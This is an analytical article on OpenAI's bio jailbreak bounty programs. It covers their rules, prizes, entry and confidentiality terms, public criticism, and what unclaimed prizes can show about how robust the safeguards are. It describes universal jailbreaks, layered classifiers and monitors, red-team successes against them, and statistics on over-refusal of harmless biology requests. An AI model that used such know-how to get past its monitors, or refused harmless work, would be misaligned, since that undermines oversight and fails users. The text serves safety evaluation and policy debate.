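# Reception and criticism of OpenAI's bio jailbreak bounties

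## The rules of the bounties and what OpenAI has published

OpenAI's bio bounties offer prizes to selected outside researchers for finding one reusable way past the safeguards meant to stop its AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The first round opened in July 2025. The fourth, announced in July 2026, has no end date and offers $50,000, twice the earlier top prize. Researchers, AI safety writers and journalists have argued over the size of the prize, the choice of entrants, the confidentiality terms and the value of the results as evidence of safety.

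The bounties test the extra safeguards that OpenAI applies to models it rates "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model is rated High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other software, and then to GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice this much, and that it was acting as a precaution.

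### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse or built filters to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so wording that works on one question fails on the next. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, defines universal jailbreaks as those that succeed across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI thinks some will probably exist for any model, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

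Such a jailbreak has to get past several layers of safeguards. The model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checks conversations and passes any that touch on a sensitive subject to a second model, which compares the answer with a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk answers. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep probing the safeguards.

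Each layer of safeguards misses some cases. On a set of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, responded safely 94.3% of the time without help from the filters. The monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Single failures are therefore expected, and OpenAI is "less concerned" about them. It reasons that someone trying to build a weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and that frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis and repeats it in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

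Suppose one dangerous request in twenty gets a useful answer, and an attacker needs ten such answers. Without a reusable method, the attacker would need about 200 attempts on average, and the roughly 190 failures would each give OpenAI a chance to notice the account. With a universal jailbreak that always works and evades the filters, the attacker would need only ten attempts, and there would be no failures for OpenAI to notice.

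A universal jailbreak does not necessarily make the model less capable. OpenAI tested this in cybersecurity by running the best jailbreak from its own automated search on a benchmark of hacking tasks. When blocking was switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

### Bug bounties and the bio bounty

Bug bounties come from computer security. A company lists the products that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw reports it privately, and the company reproduces it, usually pays according to its severity, and fixes it. Many programs then allow the researcher to publish. A "public" program is open to anyone, and a "private" one only to people the company admits. OpenAI has a general program of this type. Its *Security on the path to AGI* describes the program as rewarding researchers for "responsibly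 identifying vulnerabilities and threats within our infrastructure and products".

The bio bounties also pay cash for private reports, but OpenAI sets a fixed list of questions that its safeguards should stop the model from answering. An entrant wins the full prize by getting the model to answer all of them with one jailbreak. The announcements do not include the questions.

### The four rounds

OpenAI set the pattern for its bio bounties in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and reused most of the wording in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), dated September 5. Applications for the GPT-5 round had opened eleven days earlier, on August 25, according to the application page, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

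In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the April 2026 GPT-5.5 round into a standing program, and it has since replaced the April announcement with the July text at the same web address. The original terms are still on the application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The testing dates for the April round come from *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

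| Round | Model in scope | Task for the full prize | Prizes | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several prompts | Applications July 17 to 29; testing from July 29 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | The same | Applications August 25 to September 15; testing from September 16 |
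| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | One prompt that gets answers to five biology questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | Applications April 23 to June 22; testing April 28 to July 27 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward; GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 | Rolling applications; no end date |

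A "clean chat" is a new conversation, so an entrant cannot soften the model up over earlier messages and then bring in the prompt.

The July 2025 rules had no condition about moderation, so a prompt that drew all ten answers out of ChatGPT agent met the stated test even if it set off an automated flag. OpenAI may have judged entries more strictly than its written rules required. The GPT-5 round in September 2025 added such a condition, requiring a prompt to get past the model's refusals without triggering the filters.

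Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI had expert red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, try to get past the model's biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), sustained effort by these experts did make the model itself fail, but a classifier identified the jailbreaks that mattered most. An entrant who submitted a jailbreak that the classifier could identify to the April 2026 bounty would presumably not have won the full prize.

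For the April round, OpenAI also cut the number of questions from ten to five and changed the wording from "bio/chem safety questions" to "bio safety questions". Outsiders cannot tell whether the five questions were easier than the earlier ten, because OpenAI has not said how hard either set is, and the model and its safeguards had also changed. This time, entrants could attack the model, GPT-5.5, only in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in the ordinary ChatGPT app was out of scope.

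OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize in the April 2026 round. In 2025 it had offered this prize to the first team to clear every question using different prompts where necessary. That result is weaker than a universal jailbreak, but it still suggests that a patient person could get all the answers. In 2026, a team with five working prompts for five questions could receive only a discretionary award.

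On July 9, 2026, the date on the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5, which had 18 days of testing left. The announcement is shorter than the earlier ones and leaves some terms open. In earlier rounds, OpenAI offered the reward for "the first true universal jailbreak". In July it offered the reward for "a universal jailbreak", without explaining whether it will pay once, once per model, or for every new jailbreak that qualifies. The announcement also does not give the number of questions for GPT-5.6 or name the product in which entrants must attack it.

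### Entry, confidentiality and discretionary awards

OpenAI selects who can take part. In the first three rounds it invited people from what it called "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also considered new applicants. For the two 2025 rounds it sought experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and it asked applicants for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The July 2026 form asks for name, affiliation and experience. Entrants need an existing ChatGPT account, and those OpenAI accepts join a dedicated bounty platform. People who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply for the standing program. OpenAI has not published its criteria for accepting or rejecting applicants, and selection is one of critics' main complaints.

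Every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the 2025 rounds, an applicant's collaborators also had to sign. For the first three rounds, OpenAI stated that the NDA covers all prompts, completions (the model's responses), findings and communications. On its face, "findings" would include the fact that a jailbreak exists, and "communications" would include OpenAI's replies about it. The July 2026 announcement mentions the NDA without describing what it covers. OpenAI's bounty pages don't include the contract itself, so they don't show how long it lasts or whether it has exceptions, for instance after a fix.

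All four rounds also allow smaller awards for "partial wins", at OpenAI's discretion. The company has not set amounts for these or defined a partial win. The application pages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 list the value of an award as $0 to $25,000. An entrant who gets four answers out of five therefore can't know in advance how much they will earn, if anything.

### The stated purpose

The fullest account of the bounty's purpose is a short passage in the GPT-5.5 system card. OpenAI says the goal is to test whether "a reproducible, universal jailbreak exists" that can override the model's biosafety guardrails after deployment, so that the company can learn from it and mitigate it quickly.

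The bounty runs after deployment, unlike the red teaming that OpenAI commissions before a launch. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on April 23, 2026, and bounty testing began five days later. Bounty findings can lead to repairs but come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

In the same passage, OpenAI calls the program "public" in a sentence that also says researchers enter by invitation and application. In the usual terms of computer security, this is a private program that OpenAI has advertised publicly. OpenAI switched to "private" in July 2026 when describing the standing version.

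### Results and current scope

OpenAI's announcements and application pages for the four rounds contain no results. They do not give the number of applicants or participants, the hours they spent, the number of jailbreaks they submitted, the amounts OpenAI paid or the fixes it made. The July 2026 announcement came almost a year after the first round opened, but it covers only the new terms.

OpenAI's system cards add little information about the bounty. The bounty passage in the GPT-5.5 card describes the program but includes no figures from 2025. The GPT-5.6 card does not mention the bounty, though it covers other outside testing of the model. Four private red-teaming organizations had access from June 3, 2026 and worked for more than a month, and OpenAI states that it mitigated all their findings before launch. It adds that "additional external assessment" continues during deployment, which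 could include the bounty. The biology evaluations and biological threat model in the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card do not mention the bounty either.

GPT-6.2 followed in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces several extracts from the biology pages of its system card. One describes an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to probe for ideas about new biological threats. None of the extracts concerns the bounty, but Turner chose evaluations that seemed new and interesting, so they are weak evidence about the card as a whole.

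In these documents, OpenAI neither announces a winner nor says that the prize went unclaimed, so someone may have succeeded. The NDA restricts what participants can disclose.

The current scope is also uncertain. The latest model named in the bounty announcement is GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the program covers its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which suggests that later models will come into scope, but it also says it will communicate changes to its researchers. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and an outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether either is now a target.

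At launch, "GPT-5.6" referred to three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) records that ChatGPT moved to new versions of Sol and Luna in August, with the same set of safeguards, while Codex kept the July versions. The bounty announcement does not distinguish between them.

OpenAI gave no reason for doubling the prize. A company might raise a reward because nobody has claimed it, or because someone has and the company wants more reports of the same kind.

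## Objections to the pay and the selective entry

The April 2026 round drew a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where most commenters who gave an opinion were hostile. They thought the prize was too small and the entry rules self-defeating, and several dismissed the program as publicity. An article on PromptZone, a community site for AI users, put the number of comments at 61, but its figures need some caution because it also gives the bounty's payouts as $1,000 to $20,000, which does not match OpenAI's terms.

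The commenters are mostly anonymous and self-selected, so their mood is a poor guide to what qualified researchers think. One reported winning a larger prize in a similar contest held by a small cryptocurrency startup, but few gave any sign of having worked on jailbreaks or biology. Their arguments are more informative than the number of people making them, since anyone can check most of the arguments against OpenAI's published terms.

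Press coverage added little to these objections. heise restated the April announcement without quoting outside experts, but remarked that biosafety had probably become more sensitive for OpenAI now that the company supplies the Pentagon. The technology site Notebookcheck mentioned the prize in its headline about the new model, *OpenAI GPT 5.5 and 5.5 Pro launch with $25,000 bounty*. After the July increase, Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reported that readers could apply but might not be selected.

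Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the tests in the GPT-5.5 system card "pretty thin" in *GPT 5.5* (2026), a long review of the card, but gave the bounty only one line and did not criticize it. *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), by F41LUR3-F1R57, a small AI safety project, welcomed the bounty's precise winning condition as an answer to critics of company red teaming, who often call it "security theater" because each exercise has different aims and methods. The project was preparing its own application at the time. The digest also called the bounty "externally-auditable", which is hard to accept when OpenAI has published neither the questions nor the results.

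### Judging the size of the prize

The April terms guaranteed payment only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Commenters compared this to speculative work, in which a designer does the job before knowing whether the client will pay.

Bug bounties do normally pay only the first person to report a particular bug, as one commenter said in defense of the rule, but two people who find different bugs in the same product usually both earn rewards. In April, OpenAI promised to pay only one entrant, even if two found universal jailbreaks that had nothing in common.

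Whether the payment is too low depends on what it is compared with. Different critics have compared it with the researcher's time, the price a malicious buyer might pay, and the harm a fix could prevent.

A hypothetical researcher expects to spend 80 hours on the problem and has a 5% chance of winning. The old $25,000 prize is then worth $1,250 on average, or about $16 an hour, and the new $50,000 prize is worth about $31 an hour. To average $100 an hour, the researcher would need a 32% chance of winning the old prize or a 16% chance of winning the new one.

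A very good attacker could earn far more per hour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. The biological safeguards may be harder to beat, but anyone who won the April prize that quickly would have earned over $4,000 an hour.

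The chance of winning also depends on rivals. If a researcher has a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak, but someone else would find one first three times out of four, the chance of winning a prize that goes only to the first finder is 5%. OpenAI's July terms leave unclear whether it now pays for every qualifying jailbreak. If it does, the same 80 hours are worth $125 an hour at the new rate. For this researcher, a clear promise to pay everyone who succeeds would be worth more than the doubling of the prize.

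In ordinary security work, researchers who aren't paid for a finding can often still publish it and gain a reputation from it. The bounties' confidentiality terms remove most of that benefit, so the cash also has to compensate for its loss.

The comparison with a malicious buyer comes from computer security, where brokers buy undisclosed software flaws. In March 2025, OpenAI decided to raise its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000. CyberExperts' *OpenAI’s Six-Figure Bug Bounty*, which covers the decision, gives the standard reasoning that larger rewards make researchers more likely to report a flaw and less likely to sell it to a broker, post it publicly or keep it secret.

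This reasoning applies only partly to biological jailbreaks. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, so it can block a jailbreak or ban the buyer's account at any time, which makes the purchase risky. The buyer would also still need materials and laboratory skill. Selling a jailbreak could mean helping to commit mass murder, so most people who could find one would presumably refuse at any price, and OpenAI does not need to outbid a terrorist group to get their reports. A more realistic worry is that they will post the jailbreak for attention, or never look for one.

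Any plausible prize looks small compared with the possible harm. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $1 million, twenty times the current reward. The evidence on how much GPT-5.5 could contribute to such harm is mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, the nonprofit SecureBio tested pre-release versions with the biological content filters off, and they beat every human expert score on its tests of biology knowledge. SecureBio concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

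The harm figure shows what a report might be worth to society, not what OpenAI has to pay to get one, just as firefighters' wages aren't set by the value of the buildings they save. But it does give OpenAI a reason to pay more if a higher prize would attract even one more capable researcher.

OpenAI can afford to pay more. In September 2026 it offered $1 billion in AI credits to people defending computer systems, according to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Credits cost OpenAI less than the same sum in cash, but the offer's face value is 20,000 times the bio bounty's top prize.

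### OpenAI's other rewards

Some commenters pointed to a much larger OpenAI contest. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and offered a $500,000 prize fund for finding flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI wanted researchers, developers and hobbyists to take part. The April 2026 bio prize, for an attack on a more powerful model, was a twentieth of that fund.

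The gap narrows once the fund is divided. Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* reported that ten teams of up to five people would each receive $50,000, the same as the bio bounty's current top prize. The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a German machine learning center with a team in the top 20. The prize money averages at most about $830 per entry, less than the $1,250 in the example above, and many teams would have had to split that $830 among their members.

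In the gpt-oss-20b contest, OpenAI was also paying for different work than in the bio bounty. Entrants could run the model on a good desktop computer, with no account to lose and no outside filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as customizable and says they show their full reasoning, which gives an attacker more to study. OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies, so it had good reason to want a broad survey of weaknesses. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, noted that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning previously unidentified ones, so ten different discoveries could all win. Entrants in the bio bounty instead need one method that gets through every safeguard, and OpenAI can repair those safeguards afterwards.

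The comparison with OpenAI's own security rewards is harder for the company to answer. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company raised the usual maximum for a critical flaw in a core product to $30,000 in November 2026. An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI also pays extra for well-documented reports and to repeat contributors, and it topped up some recent awards to match the new rates, but the bio bounty announcement includes nothing similar.

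A security flaw might expose the private data of millions of users, and an engineer can usually isolate the faulty code and confirm the repair. A jailbreak exploits the behavior of a trained model, and OpenAI already expects some to exist, so it may value another example less than a new flaw in its servers. Even so, the $50,000 bio prize is higher than the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw, and only the exceptional awards are larger. A critic could reasonably reply that a working jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons should count as exceptional.

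The bio prize is generous compared with OpenAI's other rewards for reporting unsafe model behavior. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks outside ordinary security. It pays up to $7,500, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit, and covers problems such as an AI agent performing harmful actions at scale.

### Who gets to enter

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak OpenAI's public models, though OpenAI may ban them for it. Vetting only controls who can earn money by succeeding. Commenters argued that this gets the incentives backwards, because a skilled outsider whom OpenAI rejects can still find a jailbreak but cannot win the prize for reporting it, and might sell it instead. They gave no example of this happening, and the narrow market for such a jailbreak makes a sale less likely than a public post.

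Another complaint was that OpenAI is looking in the wrong place for people who can trick language models. This skill does not require a degree or a security job, and some of the people who have it would not be on a list of trusted biology experts. One commenter said they would not apply for fear of being put on a list of dangerous people.

HackAPrompt, a series of open jailbreaking contests, provides some evidence for this. One track offered $50,000 in prizes for getting a model to give instructions for chemical, biological and other weapons, and entrants needed no experience. Learn Prompting, which runs the contests, wrote that half the winners of the first edition had no background in AI red teaming, cybersecurity or AI. One of them, a psychology and biology major, won more than $28,000. Learn Prompting also cited a past winner who started without experience and also won Anthropic's contest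 to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against dangerous requests.

The organizer was recruiting entrants, so it had an incentive to stress that beginners win. If most entrants were beginners, they could take half the prizes even if the typical expert did much better. Still, the results show that a credentials filter would have excluded some of the winners. OpenAI keeps its selection criteria private, so outsiders cannot tell how many potential winners without credentials it turns away.

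One commenter who had worked with a private bug bounty said entry is usually limited because unknown testers might crash a service or get into customers' data. That risk hardly applies to someone typing questions into a chat. The commenter also suggested a better reason, that OpenAI needs to tell testers apart from people who want dangerous help, since both may ask repeatedly about pathogens. If anyone could claim to be hunting for the bounty, every would-be attacker would have an excuse. With a list of approved entrants, OpenAI can let them continue while investigating or banning anyone else who asks such questions.

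A winning entry is also hazardous, because it contains answers that OpenAI considers too dangerous to give out and a method for getting more. A contest on the scale of the open-model challenge would invite thousands of strangers to try to produce that material. It would probably also attract many worthless submissions written by chatbots, which several commenters expected even under the current rules.

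These are good reasons to limit who takes the official test, but weaker reasons to refuse to pay an outsider who finds a working jailbreak. OpenAI could accept reports from anyone, ask for a demonstration on milder forbidden requests, and have its own staff try the method on the secret questions. A universal jailbreak should not depend on the exact questions, which also answers a commenter who asked how applicants could propose an approach without seeing them. Accepting reports from anyone would still encourage some unapproved probing, and OpenAI would have to keep the right to ban those accounts. If OpenAI handled such a report under the Safety Bug Bounty instead, the finder could earn at most $7,500, compared with $50,000 for an approved entrant.

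### Marketing and legal cover

Commenters who said the bounty was marketing disagreed about what it advertised. Some thought it advertised the model's power, since paying people to test whether the model will help with bioweapons implies that it could. Others thought it advertised OpenAI's sense of responsibility.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its staff had responded to the suggestion that the risk is invented. Boaz Barak wrote that the biological risk was "very real" and that releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", and his colleague Keren Gu described the safeguards as a precaution. Mowshowitz quotes both in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025) and agrees with their reasoning. Mowshowitz could see why people might suspect Anthropic of using such warnings to sell something, but did not find the same suspicion of OpenAI plausible. A reader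 replied that the safeguards might still be "safety-washing", and asked whether they would stop anyone moderately determined.

Barak and Gu were defending their employer, so SecureBio's test results are better evidence that the danger is more than marketing. The safeguards also lost OpenAI some goodwill. One Hacker News commenter complained that Codex had refused to help with harmless analysis of coronavirus sequences. None of this shows why OpenAI runs the bounty, because a company can take a risk seriously and still design a cheap program for publicity.

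OpenAI announced the April round on the day it published the GPT-5.5 system card, and the prize made a headline. That timing fits the marketing theory, but it fits a genuine test equally well, because a flaw in a new model is most worth finding early. OpenAI's later conduct does not look much like a publicity campaign, since the company left the bounty out of the GPT-5.6 system card and has not boasted of an unclaimed prize in its bounty announcements. Internal messages showing that OpenAI chose the terms to attract press coverage, or a record of credible submissions that nobody reviewed, would be stronger evidence for the marketing theory. Records of fixes that came from submissions would be evidence against it.

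Trend Reader (2026), an anonymous commentary site, made the sharpest legal criticism. It argued that if investigators ever link GPT-5.5 to a biological attack, OpenAI will have "a defense brief written in advance", because the company can cite the bounty as proof that it did everything reasonable. The article conceded that paying for reports is rational, since OpenAI would rather hear of a jailbreak from a bounty hunter than after an attack.

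The bounty could help OpenAI defend itself against a negligence suit, as evidence that it took reasonable care. But it could also hurt that defense, because OpenAI learns of a specific weakness from each valid submission. If it failed to fix one that an attacker later used, the victims' lawyers would want that record. A company that wanted only legal protection would therefore need to avoid learning very much, for example by discouraging strong entrants or leaving their reports unread. Critics think the low pay and strict terms do discourage strong entrants, but OpenAI doubled the prize in July and dropped the application deadline, which should have the opposite effect. If OpenAI cited the bounty in a lawsuit as proof of care, that would show the program was legally useful, but proving that OpenAI created it for that purpose would take documents from when the company was planning it.

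## Whether the bounties can show that safeguards are robust

A successful entry proves that the safeguards have a weakness, because OpenAI can reproduce the jailbreak. An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are robust, because it could mean either that they withstood months of work by dozens of experts or that only a few people tried briefly. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent, and OpenAI has published none of this.

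### What repeated failure can show

Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time, which is about 3/n for large n. Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%, and 300 failures with a rate of up to about 1%.

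Even a 1% success rate is a problem if there are many attackers. If 300 more people try, each with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 95%. That person could then share the jailbreak with others until OpenAI noticed and blocked it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run two similar contests and published enough data to apply the formula to them. In the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a Claude model protected by a prototype set of filters. They could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in two months. If each participant counts as one attempt, the success rate could still have been as high as 1.6%.

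In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had ended after five days, it would have been Anthropic's second contest without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo in total, so about 0.3% of participants found a universal jailbreak. The two contests had different filters and questions, but a 0.3% success rate would fit both results.

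The count of 339 participants may leave out people who didn't pass the first question, because one of Anthropic's charts gives 339 as the number who did. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, the bug bounty company that worked with Anthropic on the demo, gives the same number of participants and the same $55,000 total payment. Anthropic had promised only $30,000, and it paid the rest to two people who cleared every question without qualifying for either advertised prize.

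Real attackers don't fit the formula well, partly because they copy each other. If 300 entrants all rely on the same 30 published methods, their failures count as closer to 30 independent attempts than 300, and the upper limit goes back to 10%. Attackers also differ greatly in skill, so a hundred failures by beginners reveal little about a team like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute, which broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI's entrants aren't a random sample of attackers, since OpenAI chooses them and the low pay may put off some of the best. A determined attacker can also keep trying, or wait for someone to invent a new technique.

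The models being attacked also change. In September 2026 OpenAI tested several models, without their filters, on a fixed set of hostile prompts that other AI models had written. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of the prompts about severe biological risks, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2%. OpenAI cautions that the prompts were designed to break earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. Still, a year of failed attacks on one model would be weak evidence of how its successor or predecessor would do. In Anthropic's demo, by contrast, all participants attacked the same unchanged filters.

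One critic of the April 2026 round predicted that the poor terms would keep serious entrants away, nobody would win, and OpenAI would then tell the press that its model was the safest in the world. OpenAI has not made that claim in its bounty announcements, the GPT-5.6 system card or the account of safeguards in the GPT-6 Astra card. It has reported that, in separate testing, four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra that met its criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how well the model still performs. OpenAI does not say how many hours the firms worked. If each firm counts as one attempt, four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, so the value of this result depends almost entirely on how good the firms are.

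### What the challenge leaves out

Five or ten fixed questions are a small sample of what someone building a weapon might ask. If success on one question doesn't affect the others, a jailbreak that works on 80% of such questions has about a 33% chance of clearing all five and an 11% chance of clearing all ten. A jailbreak that would be very useful to an attacker would therefore usually fail to win the main prize.

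Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, made a similar objection to Anthropic's first contest. He was disappointed that it was limited to universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial wins partly address this objection, but an entrant who clears four of the five questions still hasn't met the advertised test.

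A small set of questions also makes a win less informative. If the questions were a random sample of dangerous ones, clearing all five would show, with 95% confidence, only that the jailbreak works on at least 55% of dangerous questions. Clearing ten out of ten would raise that to 74%. OpenAI can run a winning jailbreak on more questions, and it does something similar with its private testers, treating success on several examples as a first filter before trying the attack on longer tasks.

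The rules for the first three rounds required one prompt in a clean chat. In its own robustness tests, OpenAI also uses simulated attackers that adapt over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. The bounty has no equivalent test, so the prize could go unclaimed even if a gradual attack over a long conversation still worked.

In April 2026 OpenAI also limited the bounty to Codex Desktop. The same model's safeguards can be weaker in one product than in another because of how each is set up. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute, in its work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, found faults in the product configuration that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Even if nobody jailbroke the model in Codex Desktop, ChatGPT could still have a fault like that.

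The design could make a win look more alarming than it is. The April rules required a winning prompt to avoid moderation but contained nothing about the failed attempts before it. By the end of the 2025 tests, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI says a real attacker who did this would probably be caught and banned. The published bounty terms do not specify whether entrants are safe from bans or whether OpenAI counts their flags.

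The bounties also ignore harmless requests. A model that refused every question about biology would survive any jailbreak contest, but it would be useless to biologists. OpenAI measures both kinds of error in its own tests of the models without filters, and its scores for recent models show why both are needed:

| Model | Severe biology requests handled safely | Harmless biology requests not wrongly refused |
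|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

On safety alone, GPT-5.4 looks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests. Anthropic says the prototype filters that survived its first contest also refused too many harmless questions and were expensive to run. Its improved version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the unguarded model, and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38%.

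SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, also checks whether OpenAI's models answer requests they should refuse or refuse harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. GPT-6 Astra's answers to the 17.1% of requests it should have refused but didn't were not all equally dangerous, so that figure is not a rate of serious failures.

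### Tests with more access

Other people who test OpenAI's safeguards get to see more than a customer would, and they usually start before the model's release.

| Test | Timing | Access | Published effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio bounty | After release | No special access mentioned | None | None |
| AI Security Institute, biology, 2025 | Before and after release | Prototype safeguards, the monitor's reasoning, no account bans | May to August, with roughly weekly meetings | More than a dozen reports, with universal jailbreaks of the monitors |
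| Four private firms, GPT-5.6 | Before release | The monitor's reasoning and live filter decisions | More than a month | All findings mitigated; number not given |
| OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 | Before release | Internal | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack cut from 10% success to 0% |
| AI Security Institute, cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 | Before release | Same as the firms, plus exact policy wording | Many jailbreaks took only hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

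The institute's 2025 work most closely resembles the bounties because it also looked for universal jailbreaks in biology. Using manual and automated attacks, it found some that got past the monitoring systems. OpenAI used them to improve the monitors, and the institute judged that the full system became substantially stronger. OpenAI published this account on September 12, 2025, four days before testing began in the GPT-5 bounty. Because OpenAI already knew that a skilled team with inside access could find such jailbreaks, an unclaimed prize could not have shown that the safeguards were unbreakable.

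The automated search for GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of about 1,000 A100 chips, a common type of AI processor, running for a month. OpenAI scored the attacks on hacking tasks. With the safeguards on, its best attack initially solved 10.0% of them, and none after further repairs. That last result applies to one attack, and the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

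It is hard to say how much this cybersecurity result implies about biology. GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of OpenAI's difficult cybersecurity cases, against 94.8% for biology. The two test sets may not be equally hard, but the figures suggest that the biological safeguards are stronger. The institute also had help that an ordinary attacker lacks. Even so, its success shows that people with a different approach can find in hours what a large automated search missed in a month, which is a good reason not to judge safety only by how much effort went into testing.

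One argument for a bounty is that it can bring in people who think differently from OpenAI's regular testers. OpenAI uses firms that have tested many of its launches, and it says their familiarity with its policies and safeguards saves time. But people who have worked on the same systems for years may develop the same habits and miss the same things. HackerOne credits the variety of techniques in Anthropic's demo with strengthening Claude's protections, although HackerOne makes money from running such programs.

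SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails against giving practical help than OpenAI's previous leading model, but they did not systematically test jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio was therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. The April bounty, which OpenAI opened on the day it published SecureBio's assessment, could in principle have helped to answer this question.

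SecureBio's later *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that a bounty is likely to miss. The report covers several versions of the model, some with parts of the safeguards switched off. One test asks for help evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. With the biological filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

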